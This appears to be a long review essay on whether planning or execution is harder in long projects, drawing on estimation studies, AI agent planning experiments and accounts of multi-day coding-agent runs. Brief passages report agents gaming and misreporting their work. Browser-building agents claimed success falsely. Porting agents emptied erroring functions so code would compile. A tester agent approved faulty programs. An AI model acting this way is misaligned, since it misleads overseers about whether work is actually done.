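The students also had years of experience handing in assignments. In another of the experiments, such experience helped only when students deliberately applied it to the task in front of them. Buehler and his colleagues asked them about a computer assignment that takes about an hour. Some students only predicted when they would finish. Others first recalled when they had finished similar assignments, which made almost no difference. A third group recalled the earlier assignments and then had to describe how this one might turn out the same way. About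 60% of that group finished when they said they would, compared with about 30% of the others.

Writing a work breakdown might help planners estimate more accurately, because it brings to mind tasks they would otherwise forget. In *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate* (2004), Justin Kruger and Matt Evans asked people to estimate how long they would need for jobs such as holiday shopping, formatting a document and preparing food. People who first listed the parts gave longer estimates, which were less biased in the cases where they could be compared with actual times. The effect was greater for more complicated jobs.

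How much this helps depends on what sort of error the planner makes. Suppose the engineer cuts her project into 64 equal tasks, and her estimate for each is typically off by 40%, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the errors are independent they mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by

40% / √64 = 5%

But if every estimate is 20% too low, the total is also 20% too low, no matter how finely she divides the work. A list also leaves out the tasks nobody has thought of.

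Planning in detail can even make predictions worse. Buehler and Griffin reported in 2003 that people who wrote a specific plan for their Christmas shopping expected to finish earlier than people who didn't, but they did not finish earlier. Kruger and Evans had people list what the job involved, whereas writing a specific plan encourages people to imagine the job going smoothly. A design document contains both a list and a plan, so we can't tell from these experiments whether writing one would make an estimate longer or shorter.

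Professionals have similar trouble. Magne Jørgensen, a Norwegian researcher, had seven teams from a software company estimate two projects each, one by adding up the parts and the other as a whole. He reported in 2004 that estimating a project as a whole seemed to be accurate only when the team could recall a very similar one, and he advised teams that couldn't to add up the parts. Domain experience therefore saves planning time when a team remembers a very similar project, because the team doesn't have to list and estimate each part.

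Reviewing an estimate doesn't help much unless something new has happened. Brooks, in *The Mythical Man-Month*, cites two studies of government contractors who carefully revised their estimates every two weeks. Before an activity began, the estimates hardly changed, however wrong they turned out to be. After it began, estimates that were too high fell steadily, but low ones stayed the same until about three weeks before the scheduled end. The order of the tasks is easier to improve on paper. Brooks found that the first chart showing which activities have to wait for which others was "always terrible", and that people had many of their ideas while drawing the second.

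A more recent trial shows that experienced people can misjudge a new element in familiar work. METR had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on open-source projects that they had worked on for about five years on average, and randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that the developers expected the tools to shorten their work by 24%, but the tools lengthened it by 19%. Afterwards the developers still believed they had saved about 20%. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgment resembles that of the engineers in the RAND study, who were most wrong about plants with new technology.

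### Borrowing experience

The usual reply to the claim that planners must have done the work themselves is that somebody must have, but not necessarily the planner. A planner can read documents, copy a standard design or ask a colleague. If this works, the results of earlier work can pass from one person to another with little effort, and an AI system could have many of them on its first day.

Lutz Prechelt and colleagues tested part of this in *Two Controlled Experiments Assessing the Usefulness of Design Pattern Documentation in Program Maintenance* (2002). Students changed well-commented programs that used design patterns, which are standard solutions to common software problems. Some students received a few extra lines that named the patterns. On tasks where the patterns mattered, these students worked faster or made fewer mistakes. The team ran the experiment with 74 graduate students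 in Germany and repeated it with 22 undergraduates in the United States.

This counts against the strictest reading of Naur. A few lines of text passed on some of the original designer's intentions, because the students already knew the patterns and needed only the names. But the programs had between 360 and 560 lines, while Naur's second example is a factory monitoring system with about 200,000 lines. The customers' programmers had its documentation and full guidance from the producer, but still regularly ran into difficulties because they misunderstood the documentation. The producer's fault-finders, who had worked on the system full-time for several years, resolved these easily.

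Good documents can nevertheless stay useful for years. Parnas and Clements describe a requirements document for the software of the A-7E, a military aircraft. Testers and maintainers were still using the document years after the software went into service. It specifies what the software has to do in each situation, with very little about how. What software has to do may be easier to write down than how to do it. An existing program's code can also show what a new version has to do, as it did when AI agents ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to another language.

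Brooks saw the opposite happen when companies moved a project from one laboratory to another. He reports that in all of the perhaps half a dozen moves he knew of, the new team in effect started again, despite having good documentation, some well-advanced designs and even some of the original people. He blames the break-up of the old team, not a lack of information. A new team might also start again because it prefers its own ideas, so these cases don't prove that the documents were inadequate, but they suggest that a manager shouldn't count on documents to save a new team much of the work.

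Asking other people has the best support. In the compiler case, group A immediately corrected mistakes that group B had not learned to avoid from the documentation. Buehler and his colleagues also found that people who predicted when somebody else would finish didn't share that person's optimism, and tended to predict a later finish than the actual one. A second opinion is therefore useful even from somebody without special knowledge of the work.

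It is less clear how much of other people's experience a planner needs to borrow. In *Designing Software for Unfamiliar Domains*, Chilana, Ko and Wobbrock (2009) observe that developers in fields such as medicine and finance often find they need years of experience to gain the necessary insight, and ask how a design team could acquire just enough of it without becoming experts. Part of the difficulty is that a newcomer doesn't know what to ask. Someone who answers the shop's telephones could probably have told the engineer in a minute that families share email addresses, but the engineer would have had to suspect that it mattered.

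## Experiments that separate planning from execution in AI systems

When a person plans a project and then carries it out, it is often hard to tell which part went wrong. Researchers can test the two parts separately in AI systems. They can give a system a correct plan and see whether it follows the plan, give the same executor plans from several planners, and erase the executor's memory and run it again. If an AI system often fails even with a perfect plan, the ability to plan in short sessions won't be enough for it to run a long project.

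### Following a correct plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed planning from the task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave a language model a dictionary that pairs five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they gave it one word, and the model had to look up the number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The words are the plan, because they determine what the model does next, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge it needs.

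Suppose the dictionary includes river = −12, apple = 40 and stone = 7, and the words come in that order. The correct totals are −12, 28 and 35. A model that answers 29 at the second turn has failed the task as a whole. If it then answers 36, it has still done the third turn correctly, because it added 7 to its previous total.

The team tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

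If a model had the same accuracy p at every turn and never corrected a mistake, the number of turns it could complete half the time would be

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per turn has a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 turns, so a gain of less than one percentage point lets it complete a task ten times as long. A limit of 15 turns corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn.

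In the experiment, however, accuracy fell as the task went on. This could happen because the text the model has to read keeps getting longer, or because earlier mistakes lead to new ones. To find out, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. The largest models, with over 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), were nearly perfect when all the past answers were correct, but even they made more mistakes as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning" and suspect it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

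This is a reason to divide a long project among several executors even if one of them could do all of it. An agent that starts fresh on the shop's task 3.3 doesn't see the mistakes another agent made in task 3.1. Models lasted longer when they could see only the most recent turns. This worked because the only part of the history they needed was the last total, so Bob could take over from Alice at any point. But an agent that forgets most of what it has seen of the shop's database may lose something it needs.

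Newer models have largely overcome the problem in this task. When the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if all the earlier answers were wrong. Another test measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. At ten seconds per word, a person would need about six hours to add up GPT-5's list.

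These models all date from 2025 or earlier. The system that made a million moves in the Towers of Hanoi without an error went much further than they did. The number of steps alone therefore seems unlikely to stop AI systems from following a simple and correct plan. Real projects are harder to carry out because there are many possible next actions and the plan may turn out to be wrong.

### A planner that knows the house

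Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, kept the executor the same and changed the planner. They trained a small language model, EAGLET, to do nothing except write plans for other models. They tested it on three collections of tasks:

- In ALFWorld, an agent does chores in a simulated house described in text, such as finding a mug, washing it and putting it on a shelf.
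- In ScienceWorld, it carries out simple science experiments, also in text.
- In WebShop, it looks for a product that fits a description and buys it.

A larger model first wrote plans from records of successfully completed tasks. The team then had a weak and a strong executor try each task with and without the plan, and discarded any plan that made either do worse. In the last stage, EAGLET wrote new plans and received a reward for each executor that did better with the plan. Each action the plan saved multiplied the reward by 1.2, so a plan that helped and cut a chore from 12 actions to 10 earned 1.2² = 1.44.

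The table shows average scores out of 100 across the three collections.

| Executor | No separate plan | Plan from EAGLET |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 88.1 |

EAGLET is a version of Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest executor in the table, yet its plans helped GPT-5. In ALFWorld, GPT-4.1 scored 79.5 with plans it wrote itself and 84.0 with EAGLET's. Unlike GPT-4.1, the small model had learned what works in ALFWorld's houses. This resembles Schraagen's finding that people's general skill did not make up for a lack of domain experience. Still, a good plan made less difference than a good executor, since GPT-5 without a plan did far better than Llama with one.

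These results give little support to the premise that AI systems can learn to plan without waiting for results. The team could reward a plan only after two executors had carried it out, which is quick for a chore of ten actions but not for a month of work.

### Separate pieces with a shared budget

*Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an arrangement very close to the one in the argument for short planning. A language model acting as supervisor divides the task into subtasks and records which depend on which. A planner and an executor then work on one subtask at a time. They see only its description, the results it depends on and what has happened since they started it. If something goes wrong, the planner changes the plan for that subtask alone. After each batch of subtasks, the supervisor can revise the ones that remain.

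Li and colleagues' method used up to 82% fewer tokens than earlier planning methods, but success rates changed little. They compared it with ReAct, a standard method in which an agent thinks, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. In ScienceWorld, it scored 56 against ReAct's 58 with the model DeepSeek-V3.2, and 53 against 51 with GPT-4o. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from several documents, it answered 73% correctly against ReAct's 72% with DeepSeek, and 69% against 73% with GPT-4o.

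The third test was TravelPlanner, in which an agent must plan a trip that fits a budget and other conditions. With DeepSeek, the new method met about 60% of the individual common-sense conditions, but under 1% of its trips met every requirement. No other method in the comparison met every requirement on more than 2.5% of trips. A likely reason is that flights, hotels and meals all draw on the same budget, so an agent can choose each sensibly and still exceed the total. More recent models may do much better.

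### Planning in advance or one step at a time

In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) compared agents that wrote a full plan and revised it only when needed with agents that planned one step, carried it out and checked the result before planning the next. The agents answered questions by looking things up with software tools. The researchers varied how many lookups depended on one another and how well the tools coped with imperfect requests.

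*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers about long tasks for AI agents, reports that agents needed between a third and half as many tokens when they made a full plan at the start as when they replanned after every step. Neither method was consistently more accurate, even on the more complicated questions. This is good evidence that an agent doesn't always have to keep reconsidering its plan.

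Occasional replanning may still not be enough for a month of work. When a lookup returns nothing, the agent can see at once that it needs to change the plan. The shop's engineer had no such signal about the shared email addresses until the third week. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks, and think that planning step by step may still be better where there is more to explore. Chen and colleagues say that nobody has yet cleanly tested whether the better method depends on how predictable the environment is.

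In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain failures on long tasks differently. They think agents choose whichever next step looks best without working out where it leads. To test this, they had a language model answer questions by following links through a network of facts. Some of the first links were traps that looked relevant but led away from the answer.

A model that judged one step at a time often chose a trap. Keeping several candidate routes open helped only a little, because the model still ranked them by how good each step looked. It did much better when it simulated a few steps beyond each option before choosing. Nearly all the difficulty was in the first choice, since every method did about equally well when forced to start with the right link and failed when forced to start with a trap.

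The paper also proves that choosing by immediate appeal can be arbitrarily bad. If a rule prefers option A to option B, one can always invent a situation in which A leads to no reward and B leads to an enormous one. The proof is simple, and it doesn't show how often real projects are like this. The experiment also made looking ahead unusually easy, because the model had an exact map of where every link led, which nobody has for an old database.

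This is consistent with the result about full plans, because an agent can write down twenty reasonable-looking steps in advance without checking where any of them leads.

### Ignoring one's own plan

A plan can also fail to help because the agent doesn't follow it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared agents that had no plan, agents that wrote a plan and kept it in view while they worked as usual, and agents whose plan the surrounding software enforced. An enforced plan had one of four forms:

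- a fixed list of steps;
- a list that the agent could revise after each step;
- a tree of subgoals that a coordinator handed out to workers, much like a work breakdown;
- several alternative plans, which the agent tried separately before a judge (also a language model) picked the best result.

The table gives the success rates of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on ALFWorld and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source software for an agent to fix.

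| | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44% | 38% |
| Plan in view but not enforced | 48% | 36% |
| Plan enforced, in the form the model chose | 72% | 42% |
| Plan enforced, in the form that did best | 92% | 44% |

The rises from 48% to 92% and from 36% to 44% are the paper's headline results. They are probably too favourable to planning. The researchers could tell which form did best only after they had tried all four. In ALFWorld it was the one with alternative plans, of which the agent tried about three for each chore. If an agent succeeds 48% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts succeeds

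1 − 0.52³ = 86%

of the time. Extra attempts could therefore explain most of the gain, provided the judge usually picks the successful one. The tree of subgoals is better evidence for enforcing a plan, because it reached 84% in ALFWorld without trying alternatives. In the software tasks it was the best form, but its 44% was only six points above having no plan. On Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on websites, enforcement gave DeepSeek no advantage over working without a plan.

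When nothing enforced the plan, agents often departed from it. In three of the four sets of tasks, they carried out all their steps in order in only 12 to 45% of runs. In ALFWorld they did so in 37 to 50% of runs when the plan had four or five steps, in 5 to 21% when it had six or seven, and almost never when it had more than ten. These figures are rough, because two people who checked a sample of 100 runs often disagreed about whether the agent had kept to its plan. Their agreement score was 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Departing from a plan also isn't always a mistake, since the plan may be bad.

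So an agent with a work breakdown also needs something to hand out the tasks and keep track of them. This is a fairly small problem for the argument that planning is short, because ordinary software can do it.

### Mistakes that nobody acts on

A more serious problem with the premise about repair is that an agent has to notice that its plan needs repair. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, most of them attempts to answer questions that required research. The language model Claude read each run and recorded the earliest mistake that led to the failure.

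Half of these mistakes came in the first 18% of the run. A mistake typically took another 67% of the run to show in the result. In 72% of the runs, the agents received evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31% of the runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but the response never removed the error.

If the same proportions held for a 160-hour project, a typical fatal mistake would happen by hour 29 and stay hidden for more than a hundred hours. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state usually wouldn't help, because in 56 of the 95 runs the mistake was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

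The study covers only failures, though, so it leaves out the mistakes that agents corrected in time and may make them look worse at repair than they are. The judge was also an AI system, Claude. In 37 of the 88 runs where people had marked the decisive mistake, Claude placed the start of the trouble earlier than they did. That isn't necessarily an error, because Claude was looking for the first thing to go wrong, while the people were looking for the step that needed correcting.

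### How short the tasks are

Almost all these experiments used tasks that would take a person minutes. The figures below are rough because they assume ten seconds per word in the running total and one minute per action in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The time for SWE-bench Verified comes from developers who reviewed its problems and thought that about nine in ten would take less than an hour.

| Task | Typical length | How many fit in a 160-hour month |
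|---|---|---|
| Running total, 15 turns | 2.5 minutes | 3,840 |
| ALFWorld | 8 to 11 actions, or about 10 minutes | 960 |
| ScienceWorld | 10 to 17 actions, or about 15 minutes | 640 |
| SWE-bench Verified | usually under an hour | more than 160 |
| GPT-5's longest running total | 6 hours | 26 |

The failed runs were also short. In one group of agent teams, half of them had at most nine steps, and in another group, half had at most 33.

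Failures on such short tasks are evidence about longer ones, because an agent that skips steps in a seven-step plan is unlikely to keep to one with seventy. Success is much weaker evidence, because a ten-minute chore requires very little look-ahead from the planner, and the executor can keep everything that has happened in view. None of these experiments compared agents given an expert's plan for a month-long project with agents that had to write their own, which would be the most direct way to find out whether planning or execution is harder at that length.

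### Judging a plan before anyone carries it out

Sam Marks suggested training AI systems on plans that people have rated. This works only if a reader can recognise a good plan before anyone has carried it out. Oota and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld by having a language model rate each plan from 0 to 3. The ratings barely predicted whether the agent succeeded, with the strongest correlation being 0.18, or about 3% of the variation in success. DeepSeek's plans written as revisable lists averaged a rating of 2.84 and led to success 64% of the time. Its alternative plans averaged 2.53 but led to success 91% of the time, though the extra attempts helped.

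Most of the average ratings were close to the maximum, so the judge may not have distinguished well between plans. A human expert might do better, and might find more to judge in a plan for a larger project.

Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang tested human experts on much longer work in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). In an earlier study, researchers in natural language processing had rated research proposals without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them, and had found the AI system's proposals more novel. Then 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned proposal, spending over 100 hours on the experiments and writing a four-page paper about the results. Other experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

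Before execution, the AI system's proposals were rated higher than the human proposals. After execution, their scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more than those of the human proposals. The AI proposals lost their lead, and the human proposals scored higher on many of the measures.

The study tests whether people can judge a plan's quality when it is written, by having experts rate the same ideas before and after someone carried them out. If the first ratings had captured what mattered, the two groups of ideas should have kept roughly the same order. The AI system's ideas fell further than the other group's. Reviewers may be stricter with a finished paper than with a proposal, which could explain a fall in all the scores but not the larger fall for the AI system's ideas. Ideas were assigned to researchers at random, so it is also unlikely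 that the AI system's ideas went to weaker researchers.

At 100 hours, these projects are much closer to a month of work than anything in the table. But there were only 43 of them, all in one field, and the AI proposals came from a 2024 model. A research proposal is also partly a bet that an idea will work, and even a well-planned experiment can show that it doesn't. The shop's engineer faces less of this uncertainty because other companies have moved databases before. Still, the result is a problem for Marks's proposal, at least for research.

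## Planning time in long runs of coding agents

Engineers at companies that sell coding agents have let the agents work on one project for hours, days or weeks, far longer than most experimental tasks take. Their reports aren't controlled comparisons, but some record what the plan contained, how long it took to write and what went wrong later. Three projects from 2026 are described in enough detail to compare: a music program, a port of existing software to another language, and a web browser.

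### A music program from one sentence

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a team of three Claude agents that Rajasekaran set up at Anthropic to build a program from a request of one to four sentences. A planner expands the request into a specification, a builder writes the program, and a tester clicks through it as a user would and reports what doesn't work. In March 2026, Rajasekaran published the times and costs of a run that began with a one-sentence request for a "fully featured" program for composing, recording and mixing music in a web browser.

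| | Time | Share of time | Cost | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | 2% | $0.46 | 0.4% |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | 55% | $71.08 | 57% |
| Three rounds of testing | 25 minutes | 11% | $10.39 | 8% |
| Two rounds of repairs | 1 hour 13 minutes | 32% | $42.77 | 34% |
| Total | 3 hours 50 minutes | | $124.70 | |

The planner left much of the design to the builder, so these figures are weaker evidence that planning is short than they seem. Rajasekaran had told the planner to be ambitious about features but to avoid detailed technical decisions, because a wrong detail in the specification could cause mistakes throughout the program. The builder worked out the design during its two hours, and the table, like most records of human projects, counts that time as building.

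The specification mainly had to be right about what a music program should do, which is well known. After the first build, the tester found that users couldn't drag clips of music along the timeline and that the instruments had no controls, although both were in the specification. After the second build, the record button still didn't record. Much of the repair work was therefore finishing features that were already in the plan. Rajasekaran made a short piece of music with the result, but considered it far from professional. The tester couldn't hear, so it was less useful for judging how the music sounded.

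In an earlier run the agents planned in much more detail. The planner turned a request for a program for making simple video games into 16 features spread over ten stages. Before each stage, the builder and the tester agreed in writing on what the builder would make and how the tester would check it. The agreement for the third stage alone had 27 criteria. The whole run took six hours, or about 36 minutes per stage on average, so the agents had to plan in detail only that far ahead. They could already see the results of the earlier stages when they wrote each agreement.

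A single agent given the same request finished in 20 minutes, for $9, but its game didn't respond to the player. The team's game worked, though one level had a wall too high to jump over. The team cost $200, about 22 times as much, and had a tester as well as a planner, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the planning contributed. But Rajasekaran reports that the builder attempted less without a planner.

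When Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the stages and their agreements, and the builder still worked coherently for over two hours. This version built the music program. An older system, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, had needed a fresh agent for each session, with written notes from the last one, because the model tended to wrap up its work early as it ran out of room for text. How finely a plan has to divide the work, and so how many planning sessions it needs, depends on the agent that carries it out.

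The 4.7 minutes also don't include Rajasekaran's own work on the system, which took several months. For example, the tester used to find real faults, decide they didn't matter and approve the program anyway. Rajasekaran had to revise its instructions several times before its judgments were reasonable.

### A port of half a million lines

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger project. Sumner created Bun, a program for running JavaScript, and joined Anthropic when it bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026, about 64 Claude agents at a time translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust. The port took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

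Before any agent wrote code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide, which is about 600 lines long according to Gergely Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Three hours is about 1% of 11 days, but Sumner prepared the port in other ways too:

- Rust's compiler has to know how long each piece of memory stays in use, while Zig leaves this to the programmer. Agents went through every field of every data structure, proposed a lifetime for the difficult ones, and had two other agents look for mistakes in each proposal.
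- Agents translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial. In its guide to large code migrations, Anthropic (2026) explains that one agent followed the porting guide, another wrote as a senior Rust engineer would, and a third used the differences to write new rules. The trial revealed two critical problems that would otherwise have affected the whole port.
- To make the new version compile faster, Sumner wanted to split it into about 100 packages, none of which could depend on each other in a circle. He rearranged the old code for this immediately before the port.

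The rearrangement wasn't enough, and circular dependencies remained after the agents had translated everything. Sumner kept the translated code and had agents decide and record where each piece belonged, then move it there. This revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which Orosz reports the agents fixed in about 12 hours, mostly overnight. The planning mistake was serious but quick to repair, because the compiler listed every place that needed work.

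Sumner also kept planning during the run. He set up about 50 automated workflows and spent most of the 11 days reading their output and having Claude change them. Two minutes after he started the full translation, agents were interfering with each other's unsaved changes, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, some agents made the code compile by replacing functions that had errors with empty ones, and he added a rule that helped reviewers reject such workarounds. If he spent two hours a day on changes like these, his planning took about 25 hours in total, not three.

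The guide could be short because the old code already showed what every part of Bun should do. Bun also had a test suite with over a million checks, written in a third language so that it worked on both versions. Sumner had worked on the code for five years, and had begun Bun by porting another program from Go to Zig by hand. That experience convinced him to translate everything at once instead of piece by piece. Orosz thinks anyone repeating the project needs an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust test suite.

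Even so, Sumner's team found 19 faults after the new version had passed all the tests. In one, agents had translated a Zig check into a Rust check that looks almost the same. Zig runs the code inside such a check in every build, but Rust removes the whole check from the released program, and this one contained a step the program needed. In another, an agent had set a size to 64 as a placeholder, with a comment that a later phase would supply the right value, but no later agent did. The original value was 2,048, and with the smaller one Bun failed on some large projects. A task can be left out of a plan this way when an executor postpones part of its work and nobody adds that part to the list.

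Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, needed more than a small trial to find a plan that worked. Over a weekend, he ported an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. Because he was also redesigning the program, he couldn't test his rules by comparing two translations of the same few files. According to Anthropic, he had agents carry out the entire port, revised the rules based on the results, discarded the code and started again. He kept only the output of the third run.

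Royce and Brooks once recommended this, and agents make it much easier to throw a version away. But Krieger wrote his final plan only after carrying out the project twice. If the three runs were equally long, working out the plan took at least twice as long as the execution he kept. The method also suits only work where a failed attempt does no harm. The shop could use it on a copy of its database, but not on the real one, which could be retired only once.

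### A browser that outgrew its plan

Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, wanted to see how well agents could build a web browser from scratch. He first asked one agent to write a detailed plan for a browser engine, the part that turns a web page's code into something people can read, and then repeatedly told it to keep going. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin reports that the agent lost track of what it was doing and often stopped and claimed success when it hadn't succeeded.

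Lin then tried several ways of organising a group of agents. When they all had equal roles and chose their own tasks, they avoided the difficult ones. Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that he had expected planning in advance to be too rigid, because the right way to divide such a project isn't obvious at the start. But in his next system, a planner set out the approach and deliverables in advance, a lead agent handed out the work, and a judge decided at the end whether to run another round. This solved many coordination problems, but when agents discovered something new, the system couldn't adjust until the next round, and some of them spent that time working in the wrong direction.

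Lin next removed the planner and let the lead agent plan as it went. With so many jobs at once, the agent began to stop at random, do the work itself and claim to have finished. The final design separated planning from execution again but let planning continue throughout. A main planner divides the project and can give a whole area to a sub-planner, which can divide its area in the same way. Each worker carries out one task and has no information about the rest. When a worker finishes, the planner that assigned the task receives a report on the result, including any concerns and unexpected findings, and can change its plan.

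This resembles the planning tree, except that the planners keep planning after the work starts. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) shows a screen from one machine whose agents were working on web page styling. After nearly 46 hours, there were nine planners, all still active, and 343 tasks, or about 38 per planner. Workers had completed 232 of the tasks. Planning lasted as long as the work, though each decision may have taken a planner only minutes.

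The longest run took about a week, with roughly 2,000 agents at its peak. Nobody could steer it once it had started, so the agents did all the replanning. Between runs, Lin and his colleagues changed the instructions. They had begun with a simple browser that didn't run JavaScript, and the agents settled on an architecture that couldn't grow into a full browser. Lin blames this on the initial specification. As with the shop's choice of identifier, the problem became apparent only later. A later run reorganised the code into many separate packages. The code was badly broken at that point, but the agents got it working again in a few days.

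People outside Cursor disagree about how good the result is, partly because they looked at different things. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), Willison, an independent programmer, reports that the project at first had no build instructions and was failing its own automatic checks. Once Cursor had added instructions, he got the browser running. It showed Google's home page mostly correctly, with some unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign, and he was impressed. But the agents had switched JavaScript off because their engine for it wasn't ready.

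Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) estimates that people would need about 110 years of work to write as much code as the browser contains. The company, which sells software for such analyses, rates the browser 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems it sees, and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture. A change would take about four times as long as in a system that scores 4. By this measure, the planners divided the work well enough for thousands of agents to write code at once, but did not divide the browser into parts that someone could change separately.

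Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain the browser engine Servo and posts online as polyglotfacto, is harsher. He examined the part of the code that decides when to redraw a page and concluded that its design makes no sense and that the agents had misread the web standard it is supposed to follow. He thinks experts should decide the architecture at every level, down to individual functions where necessary, and use agents only for slight variations on those decisions. If he is right, a short list of high-level decisions isn't enough for a browser. He examined only one part of the code, but that part affects every page.

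The agents also had much prior work to draw on. The project's files included the official specifications of web languages, and the agents used existing libraries for some jobs that Lin had wanted them to do themselves. Software Improvement Group quotes another blogger, who found that the agents had used Servo and Google's Chromium as guides in their planning documents.

A browser of this quality may not have needed a large group of agents. Within days of the interview with Lin, Willison (2026) described a basic browser engine that one skilled engineer had made with a single agent in three days. It had 20,000 lines of code, while Cursor's browser had over a million. The two programs don't do exactly the same things, and the engineer could correct the agent's direction at any time.

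### Comparing the three projects

| | Music program | Port of Bun | Cursor's browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | One sentence | Same program, different language | A new browser, with instructions that people revised between runs |
| Writing time | 4.7 minutes | 3 hours of discussion, plus an analysis of memory and a trial | No separate figure, since planners worked throughout |
| Execution | 3 hours 45 minutes | 11 days | About a week for the longest run |
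| Look-ahead | Features for the whole run, but few technical details | Rules for 1,448 files, tested early on three of them | An architecture that had to suit features added much later |
| Prior work | Months of work on the agents' instructions, familiar kind of product | Working code, test suite, five years with the program | Web standards, existing browsers and libraries |
| Replanning | Little; repairs followed the original specification | Throughout, mostly by Sumner | Throughout by agents, and between runs by people |

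The music program and the port had short initial plans, but the music program's specification left technical decisions until later, and the porting guide relied on a finished program. The browser's agents had to make more decisions that would matter much later, and that project had the most serious failure to look ahead. Three projects are too few to establish a pattern, especially since they used different models and had different aims.

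It is also hard to compare agents' planning times with those of human projects. Suppose agents write specifications 100 times as fast as people do but build software only 50 times as fast (both figures are invented). People would have needed about 8 hours to plan the music program and 188 hours to build and test it, so planning would have taken 4% of the total time instead of 2%. For Bun, three hours of planning is about 1% of the 11 days the agents took, but only 0.05% of the three years of work that Sumner thinks engineers would have needed.

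All three main accounts come from companies describing their own products. The companies are fairly open about problems along the way, but one whose agents worked for a week and produced nothing useful would have little reason to publish that. We know about Krieger's two discarded runs, for example, only because his third succeeded.

### Projects without an existing version

Several other long runs were also ports. *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* describes one in which OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, took about 12 hours to rewrite a software build tool in Rust. Codex started from an empty directory but could study the original code, and it updated its plan as it worked. Another agent monitored whether the work still met the requirements. Lin's agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own editor from one user interface framework to another. The result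 passed the early checks, though Lin said it still needed careful review.

OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* reports that Codex built a new design tool in about 25 hours without interruption. It started with no code, according to *The ExecPlan Pattern* (Vaughan, 2026). But a person had first given it what OpenAI calls a "meaty spec", so the 25 hours don't include all the planning. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* describes the plans behind such runs as "living documents", one of which kept Codex working for more than seven hours from a single request. The agent keeps revising such a plan as it works, so it plans less far ahead at a time.

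*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) describes a more informative case, Cursor's attempt to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program. The agents had the 835-page manual but no source code, copy of the program, internet access or existing tests. Lin graded their work with a test suite that the agents didn't know about. After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and every version later reached 100%.

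In an older system, planners that didn't know about each other made different designs for the same thing, and one run created three separate packages for SQL, the database query language. Lin paused that run within two hours, after it had produced more than 70,000 conflicting changes. In the new system, planners have to make the design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches of the tree decide the same question. They also record decisions in shared documents that the code refers to. With the same model, this system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. It also had other improvements, such as better reviews, so we can't attribute the drop to the planning rules alone.

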